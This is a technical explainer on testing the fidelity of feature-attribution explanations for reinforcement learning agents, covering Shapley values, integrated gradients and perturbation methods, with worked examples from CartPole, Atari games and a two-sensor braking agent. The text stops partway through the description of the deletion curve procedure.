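# Evaluating the fidelity of explanations for reinforcement learning agents: Shapley values, integrated gradients and perturbation methods

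## What an explanation of an agent's action claims, and what fidelity means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Researchers have trained agents to play video games, steer robots and manage communication networks. Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of methods for understanding why a trained agent acts as it does. Most recent agents rely on a neural network, which has too many internal numbers for anyone to tell from them why the agent took a given action. A common approach is to score each part of the agent's input by how much it mattered to the action. These scores are easy to produce but hard to check. Their fidelity is how well they match what the network's output depends on.

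### States, actions and values

At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, and training adjusts it to maximize the total reward over time.

A small example is Gymnasium's CartPole, in which the agent must keep a pole hinged on a cart from falling over. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent can push the cart left or right. Every step earns a reward of 1, and the run ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. Researchers call an input like this, where each number has its own meaning, tabular.

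Image inputs are much larger. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network to play Atari 2600 games from the screen alone, with the change in game score as the reward. They reduced each colour frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacked the last four, so one state is 28,224 numbers. Stacking gives the network access to movement, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, whereas a single frame cannot show which way a ball is travelling.

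Networks also differ in what they put out. Some give a probability for each action. The network of Mnih and colleagues, a deep Q-network or DQN, gives a Q-value for each action (4 to 18 of them, depending on the game), and the trained agent normally takes the action with the highest one. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard definitions. Write R for the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, and E for an average over what may happen. Then, for a state s and an action a:

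Q(s, a) = E[R, given that the agent takes a in s and follows its policy afterwards]

V(s) = the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy would take in s

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the overall value of the state. The advantage, A, is the value of an action minus V, so it measures how much better or worse that action is than the policy's average choice in that state.

### What an attribution claims

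Feature attribution, which scores an agent's inputs, is one of many ways to explain the agent. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) sorts the methods by what they single out: features of the input, critical moments in a game, influential training data, or the model itself, when its designers have made it readable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts them by what they explain, and counts 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain a single action and 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Feature attribution falls in the single-action group. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, and over the pixels of an image it becomes a heat map, or saliency map. Methods can compute the numbers from gradients, for instance, or by altering the input and recording what changes. Saulières found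 that only 55 of 238 papers on explaining agents compare their method's explanations with those of another.

Suppose the pole leans right, the agent pushes right, and an attribution gives 0.7 to the pole's angle and 0.1 to each of the other three features. Someone who offers this attribution claims that the network's output in this state depended mostly on the angle. The claim does not cover other states, how the network uses the angle, or whether a good policy should use it. The claim is also incomplete unless it specifies the output, because a feature can affect a Q-value while barely affecting which action the agent chooses.

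*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is about language models, but its distinctions carry over to reinforcement learning agents. It treats a heat map as a testable claim about which features drove a decision. If the top-scoring features really drove it, erasing them should change the decision. The paper also reports, without endorsing it, the assumption behind heat maps that different parts of the input contribute independently. This assumption can easily fail in CartPole. A pole that leans right and is falling calls for a different push from one that leans right and is already swinging back, so the angle's contribution depends on the angular velocity, and one score per feature cannot represent that dependence.

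It is easy to claim much more from a saliency map than it supports. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and strong players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can reach the top layers. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) shows a saliency map with a bright patch over such a tunnel. The map contains only the brightness of each pixel, so a viewer who concludes that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels is supplying the ideas of both a tunnel and an aim. A network that responded to that part of the screen for some unrelated reason could produce the same map. Distinguishing the two explanations requires moving the tunnel and checking whether the bright patch follows.

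Few researchers tested the claims they drew from saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 such claims about agents and found further or more direct experimental evidence for three. Some of the claims seem impossible to test, such as that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from image classification in which the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph of a dog, although either map would pass for an explanation on its own.

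### Fidelity and its neighbours

Fidelity, which much of the literature calls faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches what the policy's output depends on. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, a benchmark for explanations of agents, define it as alignment between the explanation and the actual rationale of the agent's decision. "Rationale" is a loose term for what happens inside a network, and nobody has an independent record of it to check the explanation against, so researchers use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no explanation simpler than the model can be faithful everywhere, because it is an approximation and loses information. They want researchers to ask how faithful an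 explanation is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

Agreement with human judgement is usually called plausibility, and people often mistake it for fidelity. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) asked three strong chess players to mark the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each of 100 puzzles, then scored saliency maps of a chess program against those marks. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, object that this measures whether the maps coincide with human reasoning. The objection seems right, because a faithful map will score badly if the program finds the move in a way no expert would.

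Testing whether explanations help people with a task does not establish fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and perform better, although none of the highlights reflect how the model reached its answer. User studies still measure whether people find an explanation useful, which is worth knowing.

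Stability is also related to fidelity but does not guarantee it. An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) restricts this requirement to neighbouring inputs, since there is no reason to expect uniform explanations for distant ones. A method that returned the same list of numbers for every state would be perfectly stable but give no information about the policy. Stability measures also presuppose that the model is smooth, as *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) points out. Where a policy switches from "left" to "right" over a tiny change in the pole's angle, a faithful explanation may have to change abruptly too.

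The third source of confusion is the word "fidelity" itself. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) uses it for how well a comprehensible model mimics the opaque one. This simpler model, called a surrogate, is trained to imitate the policy and then explained in its place. *xSRL* (2024), which summarises an agent's behaviour as a graph, reports fidelity partly in this sense, as how often the graph gives the agent's own action. A low rate of agreement is evidence against the explanation, but a high rate is much weaker evidence for it. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could reproduce most of the predictions from race. Its explanation ("this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black") would then describe a computation the original never performs.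 The same could happen in CartPole. A push to the right speeds the cart up to the right and swings the pole to the left, so the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity are related, and a surrogate might rely on one where the network relies on the other.

### Masking and the reference input

Most fidelity tests change the input and measure the effect on the output. Masking a feature means replacing its value with a stand-in so that it counts as absent. An attribution passes a test if masking a high-scoring feature changes the output a lot and masking a low-scoring one changes it little. The main fidelity metrics are computed by masking or restoring features one after another in ranked order and tracking the output.

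A network needs a value for every input feature, so the tester cannot remove a feature and has to replace its value instead. The replacement values come from a reference input, a state chosen to represent no information. For tabular inputs, the reference is usually all zeros. For images, it may be a black screen, grey patches, random noise or a blurred copy of the original.

Each of these stand-ins has a meaning of its own. In CartPole, a pole angle of zero means that the pole is perfectly upright, and a position of zero means that the cart is at the centre of the track. Every run starts with all four numbers between −0.05 and 0.05, so the all-zero state is close to where the agent always begins. It is also about as good a situation as the agent can be in. Masking the angle of a falling pole with zero therefore gives the network the input for an upright pole, rather than just withholding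 the angle. A similar problem arises in Atari games. Huber and colleagues chose black as one of their stand-ins because it resembles the background colour of most Atari games, so painting a region black acts like deleting the objects there. In Breakout, though, a black patch over the wall looks like bricks that the ball has already knocked out, which is an important event in the game.

Masking can also produce an off-distribution input, one unlike anything the agent encountered in training. For example, a Breakout screen with half its pixels scrambled never occurs in play. Training did not shape the network's output for such a screen, and Atrey and colleagues note that the learned function may not even be well-defined there. So when the output changes after masking, the cause may be the loss of information the network relied on, or it may just be the unfamiliar input.

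The same problem occurs with image classifiers. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes medical images in which masking unimportant regions pushes a classifier towards "healthy" even though the tumour is still visible. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), some common reference inputs are much further from ordinary images than others, and a standard classifier assigns some of them to a class with high confidence. The choice of reference input is therefore part of the test, and changing it can change the result for the same attribution.

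### Why agents are harder to test than classifiers

A Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is, whereas a classifier's output concerns only which label fits the image. Puri and colleagues illustrate this with a chess position in which White plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it sharply lowers the Q-value of the bishop move, because White is worse off without a queen whichever move it plays. A method that measures importance by changes in that Q-value will therefore mark the queen as a reason for the move.

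For example, suppose a CartPole agent's Q-values are 62 for "right" and 60 for "left", and masking the cart's position lowers them to 32 and 30. The gap between the actions is still 2 and the agent still pushes right, so position did not affect the choice. But a test that measures only the Q-value of the chosen action would rate position as very important, because that value fell by 30.

The advantage is meant to isolate the choice, but for an agent that always takes the best action, V equals the highest Q-value, so the chosen action's advantage is zero in every state. Wang and colleagues' network subtracts the mean estimated advantage across all actions from each action's estimate. In the example, the advantages start as 0 for "right" and −2 for "left", with a mean of −1, so the subtraction gives "right" an advantage of 1 both before and after masking, which is sensible.

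The value of a state and the advantage of an action can depend on different parts of the screen. Wang and colleagues built a network with a separate stream for each and drew saliency maps for both on the driving game Enduro. The value map was bright on the score and on the road, especially at the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was bright mainly when a car was immediately in front. Both maps describe the agent correctly, but a fidelity test that measures only one of the two quantities will give a low score to a map that describes the other. Huber and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both.

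Decisions also come in sequences. Mnih and colleagues note that feedback about an action may arrive only after thousands of time steps, and the reward that shaped a decision may not correspond to anything visible on the current screen. An attribution over that screen can only divide credit among the things on it. Sequences also affect how fidelity is tested. A tester can mask features and record the network's output in a single state, as with a classifier, or let the agent play on with those features masked and record how well it does. Cheng and colleagues describe the second measure, a drop in the agent's performance, as the common measure of fidelity in reinforcement learning. The two measures can disagree. For example, on an empty stretch of road in Enduro, masking might flip the action from left to right without losing the agent any points.

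Finally, there is no labelled test set. This affects the sampling of test cases more than the scoring, because fidelity concerns what the policy depends on, whether or not its action was good. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-supplied correct answers in any test of faithfulness, since such answers shift the test towards measuring plausibility. Someone testing explanations of an image classifier can use the same held-out images as everyone else, but someone testing explanations of an agent has to run the policy and record the states it visits, as Xiong and colleagues did to gather 125,228 state-action pairs for CartPole. A different policy would visit different states. Successive states are also nearly identical, so a thousand consecutive frames of Breakout amount to far fewer than a thousand separate tests, and the average score depends on which stretch of play the tester recorded.

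## How Shapley values, integrated gradients and perturbation methods assign importance

Every attribution method compares the policy's output in the current state with its output on altered versions of that state. The methods differ mainly in which altered versions they use, and they can assign different importance to the same inputs even when the state has only three numbers.

Suppose a driving agent scores the action "brake" as

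f = 4(x1 + x2 − x1·x2) + x3

Here x1 and x2 are two sensors that report the same obstacle (1 for an obstacle, 0 for none), and x3 is speed (1 for fast, 0 for slow). The bracket equals 1 if at least one sensor reports an obstacle and 0 if neither does, so an obstacle adds 4 to the score whether one sensor reports it or both. High speed adds 1. The current state is (1, 1, 1) and the reference input is (0, 0, 0). Keeping some features and masking the rest gives eight possible inputs:

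| Features kept | Score for "brake" |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| x1 | 4 |
| x2 | 4 |
| x3 | 1 |
| x1, x2 | 4 |
| x1, x3 | 5 |
| x2, x3 | 5 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 5 |

### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest method masks one feature at a time and records how far the score falls from 5. Without x1 the score is f(0, 1, 1) = 5, without x2 it is f(1, 0, 1) = 5, and without x3 it is f(1, 1, 0) = 4. The attribution is therefore (0, 0, 1).

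The plain gradient measures how fast the output changes as one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the state (1, 1, 1):

∂f/∂x1 = 4(1 − x2) = 0

∂f/∂x2 = 4(1 − x1) = 0

∂f/∂x3 = 1

The result is again (0, 0, 1). Both methods assign importance only to speed, although the obstacle accounts for 4 of the 5 points. The sensors get zero because each still registers the obstacle when the other is masked, so neither method tests an input in which the obstacle is gone.

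Whether (0, 0, 1) is wrong depends on the question. It is right for an engineer who wants to know what happens if one sensor fails, because nothing would happen. But someone who reads the list as a ranking of what the braking depended on will put speed first and, in a fidelity test, mask it first.

Unlike masking, the gradient also gives an input no credit where the function has levelled off, a problem known as saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though masking it with 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

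### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's joint payoff among its players. For attributions, the features are the players, and the payoff v(S) is the policy's output when only the features in the set S keep their real values. Start from the fully masked input, restore the features one by one in some order, and credit each feature with the change it causes. The Shapley value is a feature's average credit over all possible orders. With three features there are six:

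| Order of restoring | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Credit to x3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1, x2, x3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Whichever sensor comes first gets all 4 points, and each comes first in half of the orders. The attribution is (2, 2, 1).

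The usual formula groups the orders by which features come before feature i. For d features, it is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order, and the second is what i adds to them. For x1, the empty set has a weight of 1/3 and a gain of 4, the set {x3} has a weight of 1/6 and a gain of 4, and both sets that contain x2 have a gain of 0. The total is 4/3 + 4/6 = 2.

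The main argument for Shapley values is that no other formula has all four of these properties, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list as its axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between the output on the full input and the output on the fully masked one.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set get the same attribution.
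- Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference gets 0.
- Additivity: if the payoff is a sum of two payoffs, the attributions are the sums of the attributions for each.

The braking example shows how the axioms allow only one answer. The function f expands to 4·x1 + 4·x2 − 4·x1·x2 + x3, and additivity lets us treat each term separately. The dummy and efficiency axioms assign the first term to x1, the second to x2 and the last to x3. Symmetry splits the remaining −4 equally between the two sensors, so each sensor gets 4 − 2 = 2, and speed gets 1. Any payoff can be written as a sum of terms like these, so the same argument works for any policy.

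*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, derives the same formula from slightly different properties. The most distinctive is consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. Lundberg and Lee conclude that additive methods not based on Shapley values either violate consistency or produce attributions that don't add up to the model's output.

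This result takes v as given, and the axioms do not specify how to mask a feature. Sarpong and Commey describe two main options. The interventional version replaces the masked features with reference values, regardless of the values of the remaining features. The conditional version averages the output over the values that the masked features usually take, given the values of the remaining features. The two versions differ when features are correlated, as the two sensors are.

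Suppose a network ignores x2 and computes 4·x1 + x3. The conditional version gives x2 as much credit as x1, because the two sensors always agree and knowing one value is as good as knowing the other. That is hard to accept as an account of what the network's output depends on. The interventional version gives x2 no credit, but it has to use off-distribution inputs, in which one sensor detects an obstacle and the other does not, a combination that did not occur in training. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers remain divided over which version to use. The interventional version seems the better fit for fidelity as defined here, despite its use of off-distribution inputs.

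### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Computing exact Shapley values for d features requires the output for every subset of those features, which means evaluating 2^d masked inputs. CartPole's four features require 16, and 20 features require more than a million. Sarpong and Commey place the practical limit at roughly 20 features. SHAP methods use different ways to avoid evaluating every subset.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It fits a linear surrogate

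g(z) = φ_0 + φ_1·z_1 + … + φ_d·z_d

where z_i is 1 if feature i is kept and 0 if it is masked. Each masked input that keeps k of the d features has the weight

(d − 1) / [ (number of sets of size k) × k × (d − k) ]

The weight is infinite for the full and the empty input, so the surrogate has to match the policy exactly on those two. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights, the best-fitting coefficients are the Shapley values. In the braking example, the six remaining inputs each have a weight of 1/3, and the best-fitting coefficients are (2, 2, 1).

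The regression also shows how much the explanation leaves out. With x1 alone, the surrogate predicts a score of 2, but the true score is 4. It is wrong by 2 on four of the eight inputs, those with exactly one working sensor. No other list of three numbers could reduce these errors without adding errors on other inputs, because the score depends on the two sensors together, and either one is enough. The axioms ensure that the shares are fair, but not that they predict what the policy will do when a feature is missing.

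KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a random sample of masks. It needs only the policy's outputs, so it works on any agent, but it is slow. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) describes a typical set-up for tabular data, with 500 sampled sets of features and 100 sampled reference inputs. For images, the number of pixel sets is too large even to sample well, so the same paper masks pixels in groups instead.

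TreeSHAP computes Shapley values exactly and quickly, but works only on decision trees and ensembles of them. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests on single features, and an ensemble adds up the predictions of many trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced a version of TreeSHAP that masks features without a reference input. When a test uses a kept feature, the algorithm follows the branch that the state belongs to. When a test uses a masked feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training samples that went down each.

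Repeating this for every set of features would take time proportional to T·L·2^M, for T trees with up to L leaves each and M features. TreeSHAP handles all the sets in a single pass by tracking, for each set size, the share of sets that reaches each leaf. It separates the sizes because the Shapley weights depend on them. This cuts the time to T·L·D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. A later algorithm, *Linear TreeShap* (2022), takes time proportional to T·L·D.

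### TabularSHAP

Most policies are neural networks, so TreeSHAP does not apply to them directly. TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues proposed along with their benchmark, gets around this with a surrogate:

1. Run the trained agent and record the states it visits and the action it takes in each.
2. Train an ensemble of decision trees (they suggest the LightGBM library) to predict the action from the state.
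3. Apply TreeSHAP to the ensemble and present the result as an explanation of the agent.

Saulières lists 17 works that imitate a policy with a tree, more than for any other kind of surrogate, usually to produce a tree that people can read. TabularSHAP instead uses an ensemble of trees, which is too large to read, so it needs TreeSHAP.

Xiong and colleagues found that the method took 0.003 seconds per explanation in a basketball game with a state of 520 numbers, while GradientSHAP and LIME each took about 10 seconds. They also used it to debug a bot in the combat game Naraka: Bladepoint that kept repeating a basic attack when it should have moved on to a special skill. The method traced this to an input that marked the skill as unavailable. The cause was a programming error that stopped the game from registering the bot as standing on the ground after an attack.

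However, TreeSHAP's values are exact only for the ensemble, which can imitate the policy without using the inputs in the same way. In the two-sensor example, the sensors agree in every recorded state, so once a tree has split on x1, a split on x2 cannot improve its predictions. A single tree could therefore copy the agent perfectly while using only x1. TreeSHAP would then give x1 all the credit for the obstacle, although the policy treats the two sensors identically. An ensemble may split on both sensors, but the data don't force it to rely on each as much as the network does. The ensemble is also trained only on the chosen actions, which don't show how narrowly the agent preferred them to the alternatives.

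### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients (IG) to fix saturation. The gradient in the current state may be 0, but if the output differs from its value at the reference input, it must have changed somewhere in between. IG therefore adds up the gradients along the straight line from the reference x′ to the state x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i at the point x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

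In the braking example, the line consists of the points (α, α, α). The gradients for x1 and x2 are both 4(1 − α), which falls from 4 at the reference to 0 in the current state, so each integral is 2. The gradient for speed is 1 along the whole line, so its integral is 1. The result is (2, 2, 1), the same as the Shapley values. The plain gradient gives both sensors 0 because it uses only the current state, where each sensor makes the other redundant.

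The attributions add up to 5, which is f(x) − f(x′). This property, called completeness, holds for any differentiable f. By the chain rule, the rate at which f changes along the line from x′ to x is the sum over features of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i. Integrating this rate along the line gives f(x) − f(x′), and integrating each term of the sum gives that feature's attribution.

A program approximates the integral by averaging gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, and they recommend checking that the attributions add up to the correct total. With 20 points, their formula gives each sensor 1.9 in the example, for a total of 4.8 instead of 5. IG needs one gradient calculation per point, however many features there are, which makes it practical for images.

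Shapley values and IG both add up changes in f along routes from the reference input to the state. A Shapley value averages over all the routes that switch one feature at a time from its reference value to its real value, while IG takes the single straight route that moves all the features together. The two methods agree whenever f is a sum of products of distinct features and the reference is all zeros, as in the braking example, but neural networks rarely have this form.

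Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where IG and Shapley values disagree. The function returns the smaller of x1 and x2, the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line from the reference to the input, x1 is always the smaller, so IG gives it the full credit of 1. Shapley values give each feature 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both features are restored. The researchers concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

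Both methods' attributions also depend on the reference. Suppose the reference for the braking agent were (1, 0, 0), with one sensor already reporting the obstacle. The score there is 4, so only 1 point remains to explain, and both methods now return (0, 0, 1), although the policy and the state are the same. The attributions change because they divide up the difference between the score of 5 and the score at the reference.

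Because of the factor (x_i − x′_i), IG also assigns exactly 0 to any feature that equals its reference value. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, point out that with a black reference, black pixels can never appear important. In Breakout, the black pixels of a tunnel would then get an attribution of 0, even if the agent's choice depended entirely on them.

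Reinforcement learning makes it harder to choose a good reference. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing one where the output is close to zero, so that the attributions account for the whole output. For a CartPole agent, however, the Q-values at the usual all-zero reference should be close to their highest. The attributions in most states will then add up to a negative number and explain how far the state falls short of near-perfect balance.

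### DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP belong to both camps

Although these two methods are named after Shapley, they compute importance scores by working backward through the network, as gradient methods do. They therefore need access to the network itself, as well as the agent's inputs and outputs.

DeepSHAP builds on an earlier method, DeepLIFT, which runs the network on both the state and the reference input and records how much each neuron's output differs between the two. It then works backwards from the output, using the ratio of these differences at each neuron where an ordinary gradient calculation would use the slope. To see this in the braking example, write the score as a small network:

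4 − 4·ReLU(h) + x3, with h = 1 − x1 − x2

This gives the same score as f on all eight inputs in the first table. Between the reference and the state, h falls from 1 to −1 and ReLU(h) falls from 1 to 0, so ReLU(h) changes by 1/2 as much as h. Each sensor lowers h by 1, which counts as lowering ReLU(h) by 1/2 and so raising the score by 4 × 1/2 = 2. The result is (2, 2, 1) again. The plain gradient fails here because the slope of ReLU is 0 at h = −1.

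Lundberg and Lee replaced DeepLIFT's hand-picked rules with Shapley values computed for each small component of the network and chained together. Their version used a single reference, the average input. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that the SHAP values for a set of reference inputs are the average of the SHAP values computed for each reference separately.

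DeepSHAP is fast because each reference needs only about one forward and one backward pass. Xiong and colleagues measured 0.234 seconds per explanation on Breakout, the fastest of the five methods they ran on that game. But its results can be inaccurate, because chaining the Shapley values of a network's parts does not in general give the Shapley values of the whole. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classes the results of both DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as biased estimates. Sundararajan and colleagues also built two networks that compute the same function and showed that DeepLIFT attributes their outputs differently. Two agents that behave identically in every possible state could therefore receive different explanations.

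GradientSHAP is a version of IG with many references. Its basis is a method that Erion and colleagues call expected gradients:

1. Draw a reference x′ at random from a collection of inputs, such as states the agent has visited.
2. Draw a random α between 0 and 1 and compute the gradient at x′ + α(x − x′).
3. Multiply the gradient for each feature by (x_i − x′_i).
4. Repeat, and average the results.

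The average approaches the mean of the IG attributions over all the references, without requiring a full integral for each one. With only one reference, the method is just a randomized way of computing IG, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes.

With several references, a black pixel can get credit if some of them are not black at that spot, but the mix of references now affects the ranking. Suppose half the references for the braking agent are (0, 0, 0) and half are (1, 1, 0), a slow car facing an obstacle. IG gives (2, 2, 1) for the first reference and (0, 0, 1) for the second, so the average is (1, 1, 1) and speed now ties with each sensor.

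The Shapley name is somewhat misleading for GradientSHAP. On the smaller-of-two-numbers example, with (0, 0) as the only reference, it would approach IG's answer of (1, 0), whereas the Shapley values are 1/2 each. However, IG is itself a game-theoretic version of the Shapley value for quantities that vary continuously.

This overlap complicates comparisons between SHAP and gradient methods, because a good result for DeepSHAP or GradientSHAP can support either. Xiong and colleagues credit the use of gradients for these methods' results on tabular inputs, but credit SHAP's theoretical foundation for their results on images.

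### Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods alter parts of the input and compare the outputs, so they work on any agent. KernelSHAP does this too, but researchers usually reserve the term "perturbation methods" for those that do not estimate Shapley values.

**Occlusion** slides a square patch of one colour over the image. It scores the pixels under the patch by how much the chosen action's Q-value falls, q(I) − q(I′), where I is the original image and I′ the altered one. In the braking example, a patch that covers one feature at a time gives scores of (0, 0, 1). A patch that covered both sensors at once would lower the Q-value from 5 to 1, and both sensors would get a score of 4. So occlusion can detect redundant features, but only if they are close enough together for one patch to cover them.

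**Blur-based saliency** is the method of Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Solid patches add edges and colours that were not in the image, so they blur a small region instead:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M is a soft spot, close to 1 at the chosen pixel and fading to 0 around it. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, makes its position less certain without removing it. The agent in their study outputs both a policy and an estimate of the state's value, so each location gets two scores:

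policy score = ½ × the sum over actions of (logit before − logit after)²

value score = ½ × (value before − value after)²

The logits are the raw numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. To save time, Greydanus and colleagues blur only around every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarge the resulting map. Each of their 80-by-80 frames therefore needs 256 blurred inputs instead of 6,400.

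*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* describes the change in the logits as an approximate gradient in the direction of the blur. An ordinary gradient can point towards changes that make no visual sense, and the paper suggests that its maps are easier to interpret because a blur is always a plausible change. This argument supports the plausibility of the maps more than their fidelity.

The policy score can also make a region look important when blurring it does not change the policy at all. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the action probabilities unchanged, but in a policy with two actions, a blur that raised both logits by 3 would score ½ × (9 + 9) = 9. The score can also miss regions that matter. Blurring an evenly coloured area changes nothing, so the inside of a large black area scores close to 0 whatever its role.

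**SARFA**, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution, is Puri and colleagues' attempt to isolate the action that the agent chose. Call this action â, the original state s and the altered state s′. The method first turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over all actions a

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Δp measures specificity. In the CartPole example from the previous section, masking the cart's position lowered both Q-values by 30. This left the shares unchanged, so Δp is correctly 0.

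The other ingredient is relevance. In the chess position with the trapped rook and queen, removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive without affecting the value of the move that White plays. To discount such features, SARFA computes the shares again with â left out, before and after the change, and measures how much they differ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. It then combines the two ingredients:

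K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2·K·Δp / (K + Δp)

S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either is low. In the appendix to their comparison of saliency maps, Huber and colleagues define K as the divergence itself. That would reverse K's role and raise S when the other actions change, so it may just be an error in the write-up.

CartPole has only two actions, so leaving out the chosen one leaves a single action with a share of 1. D is therefore always 0 and K is always 1, and the relevance term has no effect. SARFA also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 would leave the best policy unchanged, but it would push the chosen action's share so close to 1 that moderate changes in the Q-values would barely change it.

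SARFA does not solve the redundancy problem either. Suppose the braking agent's only alternative is "coast", with a fixed score of 4. Masking either sensor alone changes nothing, so both get 0. Masking speed lowers the share of "brake" from 0.73 to 0.50, which gives S = 0.38. The attribution is (0, 0, 0.38), which again assigns no importance to the obstacle.

**RISE** masks many parts of the image at once. It generates N random masks by setting each cell of a coarse grid to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, then enlarges them smoothly to the size of the image. Multiplying the image by a mask blacks out the cells set to 0. The score of a pixel λ is

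S(λ) = 1/(p·N) × Σ q(I × M_i) × M_i(λ), summed over the N masks

A pixel's score is roughly the average Q-value over the masks that left it visible. In the braking example with p = 1/2, and enough masks to average out the noise, the scores are 4.5 for each sensor and 4 for speed. The sensors now rank first because a quarter of the masks hide both of them. The gap is small, so with few masks, chance could reverse the order.

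**LIME** also masks several parts at once, but fits a linear surrogate to the results. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Mask random combinations of superpixels and record the policy's output for each.
3. Give more weight to the altered images that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which superpixels are visible, usually with a penalty for complexity.

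The model's coefficient for each superpixel is the attribution score of every pixel in it. For tabular inputs, features replace superpixels.

LIME's user sets the weighting in step 3 by hand, and in the braking example this choice alone determines whether the obstacle gets any credit. If all eight inputs count equally, the best-fitting coefficients are (2, 2, 1), with a constant term of 1. These coefficients match the Shapley values, but the surrogate predicts 6 for the current state, where the true score is 5, because equal weights do not force it to match the policy there. If the fit uses only the original input and the three inputs with one feature masked, the coefficients are (0, 0, 1). KernelSHAP fits the same kind of surrogate, but its weights follow from the Shapley axioms.

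## How deletion and insertion curves are computed and scored

In the braking example, Shapley values and integrated gradients rank both sensors ahead of speed, while the plain gradient and masking one feature at a time rank speed first. Deletion and insertion curves are a standard way to score such rankings against the policy. For a deletion curve, a tester masks the features from most to least important and records how quickly the policy's output falls. For an insertion curve, the tester starts with every feature masked, restores them in the same order and records how quickly the output rises.

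### The procedure

The deletion curve for one state takes five steps:

1. Feed the state to the policy, and note the action it chooses and the output for that action.
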